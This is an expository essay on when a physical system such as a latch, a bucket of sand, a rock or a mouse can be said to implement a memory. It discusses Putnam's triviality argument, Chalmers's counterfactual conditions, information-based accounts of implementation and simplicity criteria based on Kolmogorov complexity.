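# When a physical system can be said to have a memory: simplicity and causal conditions on attributing functions

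## The question and the terms it needs

Physicists, biologists and engineers use the word "memory" for many things that carry effects of their past. A hard disk keeps a file as a pattern of tiny regions, each magnetised in one of two directions. A mouse that got a shock in a particular cage freezes when it returns there. A slime mould, a large single-celled organism with no brain, leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid ground it has already covered. A paper clip stays bent after someone bends it. A tree adds a ring every year, wide in a good year and narrow in a bad one. Which of these has a memory, and what would make the answer true?

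One possible answer is that all physical systems have a memory. *Memory effects in complex materials and nanoscale systems* (2010), a physics review, defines memory as the ability to store the state of a system at one time and access that information later. It says this is what every use of the word has in common, whether applied to people or computers. Whether a system has a memory then depends almost entirely on what counts as "access". A forester with a boring tool can read a century of droughts from a tree trunk, so somebody can access the information, but this doesn't show that anything in the tree ever does.

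Keim, Paulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Memory formation in matter*, are a little stricter. They grant that many materials depend on their history, but concentrate on cases where a known procedure recovers the stored input with some fidelity. The paper clip meets this condition because bending a metal one way lowers the stress at which it yields the other way, so a test of its stiffness shows which way it was last bent. A pair of gears also meets it. Gear teeth need a small gap between them to avoid jamming, so a gear that reverses has to cross the gap before it pushes its neighbour, whereas one that continues in the same direction pushes at once. A simple gearbox may therefore store one bit of information, the direction in which it was last turned.

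If a gearbox has a memory in the same sense as a mouse, we learn very little about the mouse by saying it has one. Whether a system has a memory seems to be more than a matter of definition, because a biologist who says that a mouse has a memory is committed to predictions about untested circumstances, and some of those predictions could fail. The biologist's claim is about what some state inside the mouse does, and most of the vocabulary for such claims comes from the philosophy of mind.

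### What a thing does and what it consists of

The *functional role* of a state or part is what it does in a system, that is, its causes, its effects, and how it interacts with the system's other states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* explains the idea by contrasting mousetraps with diamonds. A sprung metal bar and a tray of glue are both mousetraps because both catch mice. Cubic zirconia is hard, clear and crystalline, but it is not a diamond, because a diamond has to be a carbon crystal with a particular lattice. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, groups carburettors and kidneys with mousetraps, as things defined by what they do. To a physiologist, a kidney is whatever filters the blood and maintains certain chemical balances.

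Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*, meaning that many different materials can fill the same role. Less often mentioned is the converse, that the same kind of part can fill different roles. As Block points out, a single type of transistor can do different jobs in different machines, so even a complete inventory of what a part is made of may not determine its role. Checking for neurons therefore does not settle whether the mouse has a memory or whether the slime mould lacks one.

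In the 1960s these notions became central to the study of mind through *functionalism*, the doctrine that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in its system, not because of its internal constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes the two views it had to displace. Behaviourists had tried to replace talk of mental states with talk of dispositions to behave, but no belief leads to any particular behaviour by itself. For example, someone who expects rain will leave her umbrella at home if she enjoys getting wet. Identity theorists held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state.

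Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, used the octopus to argue against the identity theory. If pain is a brain state, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses in pain must all share one physical-chemical state, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. The same must hold for every other psychological state. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one of them, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in the octopus than in the mammal, and a single such case is enough to refute the theory. The argument depends on this unproven biological claim. Putnam conceded that the eyes of octopuses and mammals had evolved separately into nearly identical structures, so convergence in the brain was also possible.

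Putnam instead proposed a *machine table*, a list of instructions of the form "if the machine is in state $S_i$ and receives input $I_j$, it goes into state $S_k$ and produces output $O_l$". (His own version attaches probabilities to the transitions.) Each state is defined only by its place in the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) applies this idea to memory. If what makes something a memory is that it keeps information for later use, then whatever does this in a suitable system is a memory, no matter what it is made of.

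### From the table to the object

A *mapping* connects a physical system, such as a mouse, to an abstract description, such as a machine table. It is a rule that assigns physical states of the system to states of the description. For example, a staircase lamp can have one switch at the top of the stairs and one at the bottom. The switches have four combinations of positions, and the description has two states, "on" and "off". The mapping assigns the two combinations in which the switches agree to one state and the two in which they differ to the other, so no position of either switch alone corresponds to "on".

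A physical system *implements* an abstract description when it actually carries out that description. On the oldest account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to Putnam's papers of the 1960s, this requires only that a mapping exists under which the physical changes mirror the abstract ones. If the description has a step from $s_1$ to $s_2$, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to $s_1$, it goes into one that maps to $s_2$.

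The weakness is that anybody can write down a mapping, whereas implementation is supposed to be a fact about the object. If every mapping is acceptable, what an object implements may depend only on which mappings someone can write down. Philosophers have built *triviality arguments* on this point, which conclude that nearly every object implements nearly every computation. Putnam had already remarked in a parenthesis that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. He could treat the remark as harmless in that paper because his hypothesis about pain required a particular kind of table.

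### A one-bit memory

A small machine, the *one-bit memory*, will serve as an example. It has two states, 0 and 1, and four inputs: write-0, write-1, wait and read. Each cell of its table gives the next state, followed by the output if there is one.

| Present state | write-0 | write-1 | wait | read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, output "0" |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, output "1" |

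A write puts the machine into the named state, whatever its previous state. Waiting leaves the state unchanged, and so does reading, which outputs the current state. The machine therefore carries forward exactly one bit of its history. If the latest write was write-$b$, every later read gives $b$, however many waits and reads come in between, and nothing before that write has any effect.

Block shows how to define the states of such a machine without saying what they consist of, and his method applies directly here. To be in state 0 is to be in the first of two states that are related as follows: write-0 puts the machine in the first state and write-1 puts it in the second, whichever state it was in before; wait and read leave the state unchanged; and read yields "0" in the first state and "1" in the second. The definition refers to the physical world only through the inputs and outputs,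 so it does not mention voltages or synapses.

Each of the table's eight cells is a conditional that specifies what follows if the machine is in a given state and gets a given input. An actual stretch of a device's history uses only some of these cells. A device that has gone through write-0, wait and read has used three, but calling it a one-bit memory makes a claim about all eight.

The standard electronic version is the SR latch ("set-reset"), which the University of Vermont's *Latch and flip flop* works through gate by gate. It consists of two NOR gates, a NOR gate being a component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0. Each gate's output feeds one input of the other gate. The two inputs left over are the wires $S$ and $R$. With $Q$ and $Q'$ for the two outputs, the circuit obeys

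$$Q = \neg(R \lor Q'), \qquad Q' = \neg(S \lor Q).$$

When $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, the second equation gives $Q' = 0$ whatever $Q$ was before, and the first then gives $Q = \neg(0 \lor 0) = 1$. When $S = 0$ and $R = 1$, the same reasoning gives $Q = 0$ and $Q' = 1$. When both wires are at 0, the equations reduce to $Q = \neg Q'$ and $Q' = \neg Q$, which have two solutions, and the present input does not determine which one holds. The circuit stays in the state it is already in, because each gate's output holds the other gate in place, so its state depends on past input.

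The latch has no input for reading, since $Q$ is available all the time. To match the table one has to add a switch that connects $Q$ to an output wire. The mapping is then:

| One-bit memory | Latch with switch |
|---|---|
| state 0 | $Q$ low, $Q'$ high |
| state 1 | $Q$ high, $Q'$ low |
| write-0 | $S = 0$, $R = 1$ |
| write-1 | $S = 1$, $R = 0$ |
| wait | $S = R = 0$, switch open |
| read | $S = R = 0$, switch closed |

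Even this clean mapping leaves out much of the physics. A range of voltages counts as "high". The combination $S = R = 1$ has no counterpart in the table, and other circuitry has to prevent it. During switching, $Q'$ is briefly not the opposite of $Q$. When the power comes on, the circuit settles unpredictably into one state or the other, and the stored bit lasts only as long as the power does. So the latch implements the one-bit memory only when it has power, has been written to at least once, and has had time to settle. Such conditions are normal, and a mapping is no worse for covering only some of the physical states or grouping many of them together.

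Multiple realisability suggests that a bucket of sand could do the same job, and it very nearly can. Paulsen and Keim (2024), in *Mechanical memories in solids, from disorder to design*, describe how to store a yes or a no by twisting a rod in the sand, clockwise for yes and anticlockwise for no. Experiments on a similar packing, a layer of discs, show that turning creates chains of strongly loaded contacts that spiral in the direction of the turn and remain after it stops. To read the bit, a second person turns the rod clockwise. The resistance settles almost at once if the last turn was also clockwise, but takes longer if it was anticlockwise, because the grains have to rearrange.

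But reading the sand requires a clockwise turn, which leaves it in the "yes" state whatever was there before, so a third person would always find a "yes". In the table above, reading state 0 leaves the machine in state 0, whereas reading a "no" in the sand changes it to a "yes". The bucket therefore implements a slightly different one-bit machine, whose read-out destroys what it reads. If the reader turned the rod back after finding a "no", the bucket and the reader together would satisfy the table. Which system has the function can thus depend on where one draws the system's boundary, and this is relevant to an organism that leaves its slime on the ground outside itself.

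### Two demands that share a name

The latch and the sand each have an obvious mapping. When no mapping is obvious, people tend to appeal to parsimony, a term they use for two different requirements.

One condition is that the mapping from physics to function should be simple. "High is 1, low is 0" is a better candidate than a rule with many exceptions. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, a 2019 paper by Millhouse, formalizes this condition. An interpretation must first preserve the machine's counterfactuals, meaning what the machine would have done on other inputs. The paper then compares the remaining interpretations by the Kolmogorov complexity of their mappings, which is the length of the shortest program that produces each mapping.

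The other demand is that an explanation should posit no more than is needed to account for the evidence. Here the competing explanations are hypotheses about what happens in the system. One is that the system stores something, and another is a *memoryless model*, in which the response depends only on the present input.

A system can have a short mapping to a memory without showing behavior that requires a memory to explain it, or show such behavior without having a short mapping. Suppose a sealed box has a button and a lamp that is lit only while the button is down. Inside is a latch. Pressing the button puts a pulse on $S$, releasing it puts a pulse on $R$, and $Q$ drives the lamp. The mapping from this circuit to a one-bit memory is about as short as mappings get. Yet somebody who has only watched the button and the lamp has no reason to posit a memory, because a plain wire between them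 would produce the same behavior. With the box open, we can press the button and then hold both input wires at 0 while releasing it. The lamp stays lit, which would not happen with a plain wire. Conversely, a device might spread its one bit over thousands of physical variables by an irregular code, so that the mapping is very long, while its response to a test today depends on what somebody did to it yesterday and no memoryless model will fit.

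So a simple mapping is not evidence that the behaviour requires a memory, nor does such behaviour guarantee a simple mapping. In arguments about slime moulds and plants, it is easy to mistake one for the other.

The latch's engineer decided beforehand which voltages count, what each part is for, and that the result should be a memory. Nobody did this for the mouse or the tree, which leaves three questions. Which mappings from physical to functional states are allowed? How can an investigator find out what role a part plays in a system that nobody designed? And what does the role of memory require, both in how long the stored state must last and in whether the system must read it itself, as the mouse does and the tree perhaps does not? (Whether a system with a memory is also intelligent or conscious is a separate question.) The question about mappings has to come first, because if any mapping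 is allowed, the tree, the paper clip and the bucket of sand all implement the one-bit memory along with almost every other table, and there is no particular role left for an investigator to find.

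## Why a mapping must be causal

The oldest account of implementation, now called the *simple mapping account*, requires only a mapping under which the physical changes mirror the abstract ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a physical system usually has uncountably many states, unlike a machine table, so the mapping has to group physical states together or leave some out.

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, credits the account with making implementation objective. Whether a suitable mapping exists doesn't depend on anyone's interests or opinions. But the account doesn't limit which physical states a mapping may group together, so suitable mappings are very easy to find.

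According to Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss claimed in the 1970s that we can take a bucket of water in the sun to implement the functional organisation of a human being, if we sort the water's states into suitable categories. John Searle later made a similar claim about a brick wall. A typical wall contains more than $10^{25}$ atoms, all in motion, and Searle thought it almost certain that some pattern in this activity has the same structure as the electrical activity of a computer running a word processor. He did not identify the pattern, and Sprevak notes that one might reasonably ask him to. Hilary Putnam gave a recipe for finding such a pattern in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*.

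### Putnam's proof

Putnam claimed as a theorem that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A *finite automaton* is a machine table with finitely many states. An *open* system, such as a rock, is one that its surroundings can affect. He began with automata that have no inputs or outputs and only go from state to state.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's proof, which makes two assumptions about physics. The first is that the physical fields in and around a system are continuous. The second, on which the proof mainly depends, is that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam argued that radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every such system, so it is always at least slightly different from before. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel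 out, but he grants the assumption because the result would still be striking if it held only for systems that never repeat a state.

We can divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Let $s_1$ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second, and so on up to $s_7$. Since the rock never repeats a total state, the sets do not overlap. Putnam's sample automaton alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes ABABABA. We define the physical state $a$ as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and the physical state $b$ as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$", and map $a$ to A and $b$ to B. The rock then goes through $abababa$, which matches the automaton's sequence. Putnam uses continuity to argue that the rock's being in $a$ during one minute causes it to be in $b$ during the next.

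The recipe works for any other sequence of states, and with enough liberality it extends to inputs. Sprevak describes how. A thin layer at the rock's surface is itself an open system with its own unrepeated sequence of states, and a mapping can treat these as inputs. If $u_1$ to $u_7$ are the layer's states in the seven minutes, we can find a run of the one-bit memory in the rock:

| Minute from | Rock | Surface | State of the memory | Input |
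|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $s_1$ | $u_1$ | 0 | write-1 |
| 12:01 | $s_2$ | $u_2$ | 1 | wait |
| 12:02 | $s_3$ | $u_3$ | 1 | read (output "1") |
| 12:03 | $s_4$ | $u_4$ | 1 | write-0 |
| 12:04 | $s_5$ | $u_5$ | 0 | wait |
| 12:05 | $s_6$ | $u_6$ | 0 | read (output "0") |
| 12:06 | $s_7$ | $u_7$ | 0 | end of run |

State 1 is "$s_2$ or $s_3$ or $s_4$", state 0 is "$s_1$ or $s_5$ or $s_6$ or $s_7$", and the input *wait* is "$u_2$ or $u_5$". Another patch of surface can supply the outputs. The run uses six of the table's eight cells. The mapping still satisfies the other two, because a condition on what happens whenever the rock is in state 0 and receives write-0 is trivially true if that never happens. So on the simple mapping account, the rock stored a 1, kept it, returned it and then stored a 0, although nobody went near it.

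Many legitimate states consist of other states joined by "or", so that alone is no reason to reject a mapping. The staircase lamp is "on" in either of two combinations of switch positions, and Sprevak adds that countless microscopic arrangements share the same thermal energy or electric charge. Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that would rule out the unwanted mappings (measures of simplicity, discussed next, are an attempt to draw one), and he looks for the fault elsewhere.

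### What the rock would have done

On the simple mapping account, "whenever the rock is in state $a$, it goes into state $b$" only describes what happened between 12:00 and 12:07. Chalmers also requires that if the rock were in $a$, however it got there, it would go into $b$. He calls this a *strong conditional*, and an account of implementation that requires such conditionals is a *counterfactual account*. *Computational Implementation* (2016) similarly requires that a system *reliably* conform to the instructions of the model it implements.

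The rock fails this requirement even for the steps it took. It is an open system, so a slightly different environment, such as one extra photon at 12:02, might have put it in a total state outside all seven sets, and the mapping assigns nothing to such a state. The rock also fails for the steps it did not take. The table specifies what happens if write-1 arrives in state 1, but no fact about the rock corresponds to that entry.

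Putnam tried to show that the steps were causal. He argued that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could calculate that the rock will be in $b$ if it knew that the rock is in $a$ at some time and knew the conditions at the rock's boundary then and afterwards. Chalmers objects to including the later conditions, because they contain the influences that might have been different. Putnam also distrusted counterfactuals, because a well-known analysis explains them by the similarity of possible worlds, which is a vague notion. But a strong conditional does not depend on which worlds resemble ours. Like a law, it covers all, or perhaps most, of the situations in which the system is in the given state.

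Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite time, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run with one input. The rock above has a trace of the one-bit memory, and a videotape of a mouse has a trace of the mouse. But a trace is not enough to support the biologist's claim about the mouse, which also covers untested circumstances.

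The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the stricter accounts using a simpler example, a rock that lies in the morning sun and warms from temperature $T$ to $T+1$, $T+2$ and $T+3$. If we map $T$ and $T+2$ to 0, and $T+1$ and $T+3$ to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, like an automaton that flips its state at every step. On the counterfactual account, the rock does not implement this automaton, because in the evening a rock at $T$ may well cool instead. On a *causal account*, the physical state at the start of a step must cause the state at the end, but the sun causes the warming here, not the rock's earlier temperature. On a *dispositional account*, the system itself must have a disposition to make the step, and a rock at $T$ has no disposition to go to $T+1$.

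These accounts agree about the rock in the sun but can disagree about a rock in a well-regulated oven. If the oven adds one degree a minute at any time of day, a rock at $T$ would reliably go to $T+1$, so the counterfactual holds. But the oven causes the rise, so on the causal account the rock alone still does not implement the automaton, though the rock and the oven together may. The difference matters for memory because someone whose friend reminds him of his appointments every morning may keep them all without remembering any.

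A mapping is *causally faithful* if changing the physical state has the effects that the abstract description predicts, including in cases that never occurred. We can test this with an *intervention*, which means setting a state or part to a chosen value from outside and seeing what follows. If we force the latch's $Q$ high, let go and then close the switch, the output wire carries a "1", as the description predicts.

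### A clock and a dial

In the same paper, Chalmers shows that a machine without inputs can easily satisfy the strong conditionals. It needs only a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whichever state somebody puts it. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial, and radioactive decay might serve as the clock. Sprevak suggests putting a wristwatch inside the system.

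Consider an automaton with four states, in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. On its actual run it starts in A and never visits C or D. With the dial at 1, assign the successive clock states to A, B, A, B and so on. Then use dial setting 2 for the states that the run leaves out:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial 2** | C | D | A | B |

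Each state of the automaton corresponds to all the cells with its letter, joined by "or". From any cell, the clock moves the system one cell to the right, where the letter is always the one the automaton requires. The system never enters the second row, but that row works too, because the clock would have run through it just as reliably if somebody had turned the dial to 2 at the start. An automaton with more unvisited states needs more dial settings. The last column needs a successor, so the clock should never run out, which Chalmers does not find especially unrealistic. Since the clock runs by its own mechanism, requiring causes or dispositions does not exclude this construction either.

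Chalmers attributes this to the automata rather than the conditionals. An automaton without inputs can only follow a fixed sequence of states until it enters a loop, and a clock and a dial have enough structure to do that. He says that a wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person but would not be a cognitive system, because cognition requires being able to function in more than one way.

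The one-bit memory does have inputs, but a clock's next state doesn't depend on them. In the run above, the rock received write-0 at 12:03. If it had received wait instead, the table would have required it to stay in state 1. A clock moves to the same next physical state in either case, and the mapping has already assigned that state to 0. Regrouping the physical states can't fix this, because the same physical state would have to map to 0 after one input and 1 after the other.

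### A record of past inputs

Putnam made a more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He accepted that inputs and outputs cannot be mapped as freely as internal states, so a system must at least respond to the right inputs with the right outputs. But he argued that any system that does so implements every automaton with the same pattern of responses. Functionalism would then imply the behaviourism it was supposed to replace, since having the right organisation would amount to behaving in the right way.

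Chalmers compares two automata to show how permissive this would be. One outputs 0 for any input. The other receives a number, works out at length whether it is prime, and then outputs 0 either way. The two behave identically, but the first surely does not test for primes.

The zero device fails the strong conditionals because nothing ensures that its internal states would have changed appropriately if the inputs had been different. Chalmers shows how to repair it with a dial and an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a tape recorder. The recorder's state after each sequence is mapped to the state the prime-testing automaton would be in after the same sequence. No physical state has to stand for two abstract states, because no two sequences lead to the same physical state. The dial provides physical states for any abstract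 states that no sequence reaches. All the strong conditionals then hold, so the zero device with a recorder and a dial implements the prime-tester. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind. Two people who behave alike would implement the same automata as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

This result is less damaging for memory than for prime-testing. The recorder does no arithmetic, since whoever wrote the mapping did it all, but it does store its inputs. To follow the one-bit table under any mapping, a system must be in different physical states after write-0 and write-1, and the difference must last through the waits. So the strong conditionals, which are too weak to tell a prime-tester from a device that outputs zeros, already exclude any system on which inputs have no lasting effect. The dial is itself a small memory because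 it stays where somebody puts it, as the table requires for writing and waiting.

Inputs can leave a lasting difference in a system without that difference producing the later output. Suppose a latch drives an output wire, and a tape recorder beside it records the same inputs but drives nothing. We could map the tape to 0 or 1 according to the last write on it, and in normal operation the outputs would always agree with this mapping. But if we edit the tape so that the last write changes from write-1 to write-0, and leave the latch alone, a read still yields "1". Only the mapping from the latch is causally faithful, because the latch drives the output.

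Chalmers considers a condition of this kind, which would require the recorder to be causally relevant to the system's function. He is unsure it would work, because an automaton could perform complex calculations but always output 0, and then none of its internal states would affect the output. This problem doesn't arise for the one-bit memory, because its output depends on its state.

### Separate parts for separate states

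Chalmers's own remedy is to describe the machine's internal state in more detail. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, the internal state is a list of substates $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$, and the table specifies how each new substate depends on the old substates and the inputs. A system implements the automaton only if each position in the list corresponds to a separate physical region. For example, a memory with three one-bit cells, described as an ordinary automaton, has eight unstructured states, from 000 to 111. Any eight groups of physical states can stand for them, provided the transitions match the table. Described as a combinatorial automaton, the same memory needs three separate regions, and if someone changes only the middle one, the system must then behave as the table specifies for the new combination.

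Suppose a tape recorder has three regions, each keeping its own record of the inputs. What a region does next then depends only on its own past and the new input, but in most tables it also depends on the other regions. To follow such a table, every region would have to copy the records of all three at every step and add the new input. The records would triple in length each time, and after 100 steps they would be $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, times their original length. Chalmers concludes that no practically possible system, and probably no physically possible one, implements a combinatorial automaton in this way. It remains logically possible, though, and he thinks a better account would exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each step.

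The new condition adds nothing for the one-bit memory as the table defines it, because a list with one item is no different from a single state. It becomes useful when a hypothesis divides the memory into parts, such as a store and a switch that connects the store to the output. A biologist who claims that the mouse has a store in one place and a read-out process in another can then be right that the mouse has the memory but wrong about its parts.

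Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Some real machines keep values separate without them. Signals of different frequencies can carry separate values through the same space, as in AM radio, and a mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory, stores bits as pulses that travel through the same tube and differ only in timing. Chalmers himself mentions virtual memory, which moves data from place to place while a program runs, and allows that a weaker kind of independence might be enough. But he needs some such condition, because without it every system that implements the eight-state automaton would also implement the three-cell one.

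Sprevak argues that separate regions are not sufficient. He divides a physical system into adjoining regions. By Putnam's argument, each region implements every automaton, and its borders with its neighbours can serve as inputs and outputs, as the surface of the rock did. So the system implements the whole list. He adds that giving these transitions counterfactual force "is not hard", but does not show how. The tripling records suggest it would be very hard, because a region that responds correctly to every change in its neighbours must carry information about those changes.

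Sprevak also complains that a combinatorial automaton doesn't distinguish data from control. A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, has a control unit, the head, that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If we translate it into a combinatorial automaton, the state of the head and the squares of the tape become items in one list. A combinatorial description can therefore get every transition right without showing which part is the memory.

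In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith describes a 2009 article in which he extends the triviality arguments. He says they conclude that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. He and Chalmers disagree about how much recombination to require. Chalmers requires every physical state that maps to a value of one part to work properly with every physical state that maps to any value of the other parts. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is too strong for anything that ages, since a brain would have to behave correctly with one part in a state typical of infancy and the rest in states typical of old age. But if the requirement covers only combinations that can actually arise, a mapping can again group states by date, as Putnam's did. Godfrey-Smith believes that functionalists can resist the triviality arguments, but that they must then admit that functional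 description depends more on physical detail than they usually suppose.

### No more and no less information

Many simple systems also satisfy strong conditionals. Everything implements at least a single-state automaton, and philosophers call the view that every physical system performs some computation *limited pancomputationalism*. *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?* recommends keeping the counterfactual account and accepting this consequence. Chalmers is not worried by it either, since few systems will implement any given complex automaton. But a one-bit memory is about as simple as a useful automaton with inputs can be. A boulder that can rest in either of two hollows stays in whichever one somebody rolls it into, so it already meets the conditions for writing a bit and for keeping it.

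Anderson and Piccinini (2017), in *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems*, argued that claims of this modest sort do little more than recognise causal similarities between physical processes and the most primitive computing processes. Their 2024 book, *The Physical Signature of Computation*, develops a stricter *robust mapping account*. It requires physical states for every value of every variable in the description, and physical transitions that match the abstract ones. Its main novelty is a condition on information, which Anderson and Piccinini's *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* call physical-computational equivalence: a physical state must carry neither more nor less information about the computation than the abstract state it maps to. With $C$ for the course of the computation, $p$ for a physical state and $f$ for the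 mapping, one can write this as

$$P(C \mid p) = P(C \mid f(p)) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that the mapping covers.}$$

The warming rock violates the condition. Its run is 0101, so knowing that the abstract state is 0 doesn't settle whether this is the first 0 or the second, but knowing that the temperature is $T$ does. If all four moments of the run are equally likely, the temperature carries exactly one bit more than the abstract state. The rock that "ran" the one-bit memory violates the condition more severely, because $s_2$ fixes the whole remaining run, including inputs that haven't arrived yet, whereas state 1 fixes only what a read would yield.

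In the clock-and-dial table, we can tell from the A under clock 3 in the second row that the automaton started in C, but not from the abstract state A alone. Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that in their view the mapping in a construction of this type gives only a *weak* description, because it satisfies their conditions on states and transitions but not the one on information. A *robust* description meets all three conditions, and a *strong* one also requires that an agent be able to use the system for computing.

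The latch passes this test. Suppose $Q$ counts as high at both 4.8 and 5.0 volts. A read yields "1" at either voltage, and we can't tell from either one how long ago the write happened or which input will come next. Knowing the exact voltage is therefore no more useful than knowing that the state is 1.

Stores that fade are harder to judge. A capacitor that holds a bit as electric charge slowly leaks, so its voltage indicates roughly how long ago it was last written, whereas state 1 of the table doesn't include this information. If we apply the condition strictly, the capacitor is not a one-bit memory, although most computers use such capacitors for their main memory. One could reply by adding the passage of time to the description, or by ignoring voltage differences that the read-out cannot detect. Traces in organisms may also fade, so they probably raise the same problem. Kersten remarks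 that the book concentrates on computer science and engineering and leaves unclear how the account fits modelling practice in fields such as neuroscience.

The boulder passes too, at least for writing and waiting, since its position shows which hollow somebody last rolled it into and nothing else about the sequence of inputs. But nothing responds to its position. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026), a preprint, explicitly requires such a response. An observer can match the positions of a rock in flight to symbols afterwards, but the paper classes the claim that the rock computes its trajectory as a projection by the observer. For real computation it requires robust groupings of physical states, transitions that the physics preserves, and a physically organised way of writing in and reading out. The walking droplet is a similar case. It is a drop of liquid that bounces across a vibrating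 bath and is steered by the waves from its earlier bounces. Its path depends on its history, but on this view it becomes part of a computing device only if something couples its wave memory to a robust read-out.

### Leaving the mapping free

Schweizer rejects these restrictions and keeps the simple mapping account as the standard, because it is minimal and elegant and starts directly from the mathematical theory of computation. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* observes that most people who reply to the triviality arguments accept that an unrestricted mapping account would undermine the computational theory of mind, and so they add constraints. Schweizer denies that it would. He thinks the arguments threaten only the thesis that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind, which he says we should reject anyway. For him, the need for a computational explanation comes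 from the phenomenon we want to explain, not from the concept of implementation, so even if rocks implement word processors, nothing they do needs to be explained in those terms.

*Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?* also holds that computational descriptions can be informative even if a great many of them are true of every object, because there can be principled reasons for choosing one. Similarly, a pile of playing cards is both one pack and fifty-two cards, but this doesn't make counting trivial, because anyone who asks how many there are has packs or cards in mind.

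This is a fair reply to the charge that computational descriptions are worthless, but the causal condition is still needed. Nobody could have written down the mapping for Putnam's rock at 12:00, because the sets $s_1$ to $s_7$ consist of the states that the rock went on to occupy. For the same reason, the mapping implies nothing about 12:08. The latch's mapping was available before anyone switched the latch on, and it predicts the output after sequences of inputs that nobody has tried. If a biologist explains a mouse's freezing by a stored state, the explanation implies that the mouse would behave differently if that state were different. Someone who accepts every mapping as an implementation still has to ask which mappings support such claims, and the causal condition was meant to answer that question. The two sides differ mainly on whether to say that the rock has no memory or that it has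 one which explains nothing.

A mapping can be causally faithful and fixed in advance and still be a list of a million separate cases, each correct, with no rule that connects them.

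## Why a mapping must be simple, and how simplicity is measured

Every entry in such a list may be correct even though the object plays no part in producing the memory's states. Suppose a one-bit memory goes through 1,000 steps with random inputs, and we map the same run onto a rock. In Putnam's construction, the rock is in a new physical state at every step, and we write a 0 or a 1 beside each state as the run requires. The list takes one bit per step, or 1,000 bits. (If the four inputs are equally likely, the memory changes state at only a quarter of the steps, and the best possible code averages about 811 bits.) Anyone who has the list can recite all 1,000 states without looking at the rock. The list has no entry for step 1,001, and when that step comes we can add whichever symbol the memory's table requires, so nothing the rock does could show the mapping to be wrong.

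We can assign states to a one-volt latch with the rule "above 0.5 volts is 1". At eight bits a character, the rule takes 160 bits, whether the run has 1,000 steps or a billion. It contains nothing about the run, so we have to measure the latch at step 700 to know its state then. The rule also covers step 1,001. If the voltage is 0.9 then, the latch is in state 1 and a read must give "1". An experiment could show that prediction to be false.

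The list differs from the rule because it grows with the run, not because it always needs more bits. For a run of 100 steps, the list would be shorter than the rule. The mapping for the rock's seven-minute run needs only seven bits, and it fails because it isn't causally faithful. One bit a step also underestimates what the rock's mapping needs, since it assumes that we know which step we are at. A mapping applies to physical states, not to times, so it would have to include a way to recognise the rock's total state at each step. This would take few extra bits if there were a wristwatch inside the rock, but otherwise it could take far more than the list itself.

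### The shortest program

To compare mappings, we need a measure that doesn't depend on how wordily somebody wrote them down. Kolmogorov complexity supplies one. Choose a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, and let $|p|$ be the number of bits in a program $p$. The complexity of an object $x$ is then

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. For a mapping, the relevant program takes a physical state and returns an abstract state. No general procedure can compute the complexity $K$. The length of any program that computes the mapping is an upper bound on the mapping's complexity, but usually nobody can prove that there is no shorter program.

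An interpretation, as *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* defines it, is a pair of functions. The first, $f$, takes states of the physical system to states of the abstract machine. The second, $g$, runs in the other direction, from the machine's inputs to interventions in the physical system. For the latch, $f$ is the voltage rule, and $g$ takes write-1 to "raise $S$ for a moment and keep $R$ low". If $\delta$ stands for the machine's table, we can write the demand that the interpretation preserve counterfactuals as

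$$f(\text{the state that follows if we do } g(i) \text{ in state } p) = \delta(f(p), i)$$

for every input $i$ and every physical state $p$ that $f$ covers. Among the interpretations that meet this demand, the criterion favours the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

The direction of $g$ matters because it requires each input to be something an experimenter could do. In the rock's run, the state of its surface at 12:03 counted as write-0, but there is no recipe for writing a 0 to the rock at another time.

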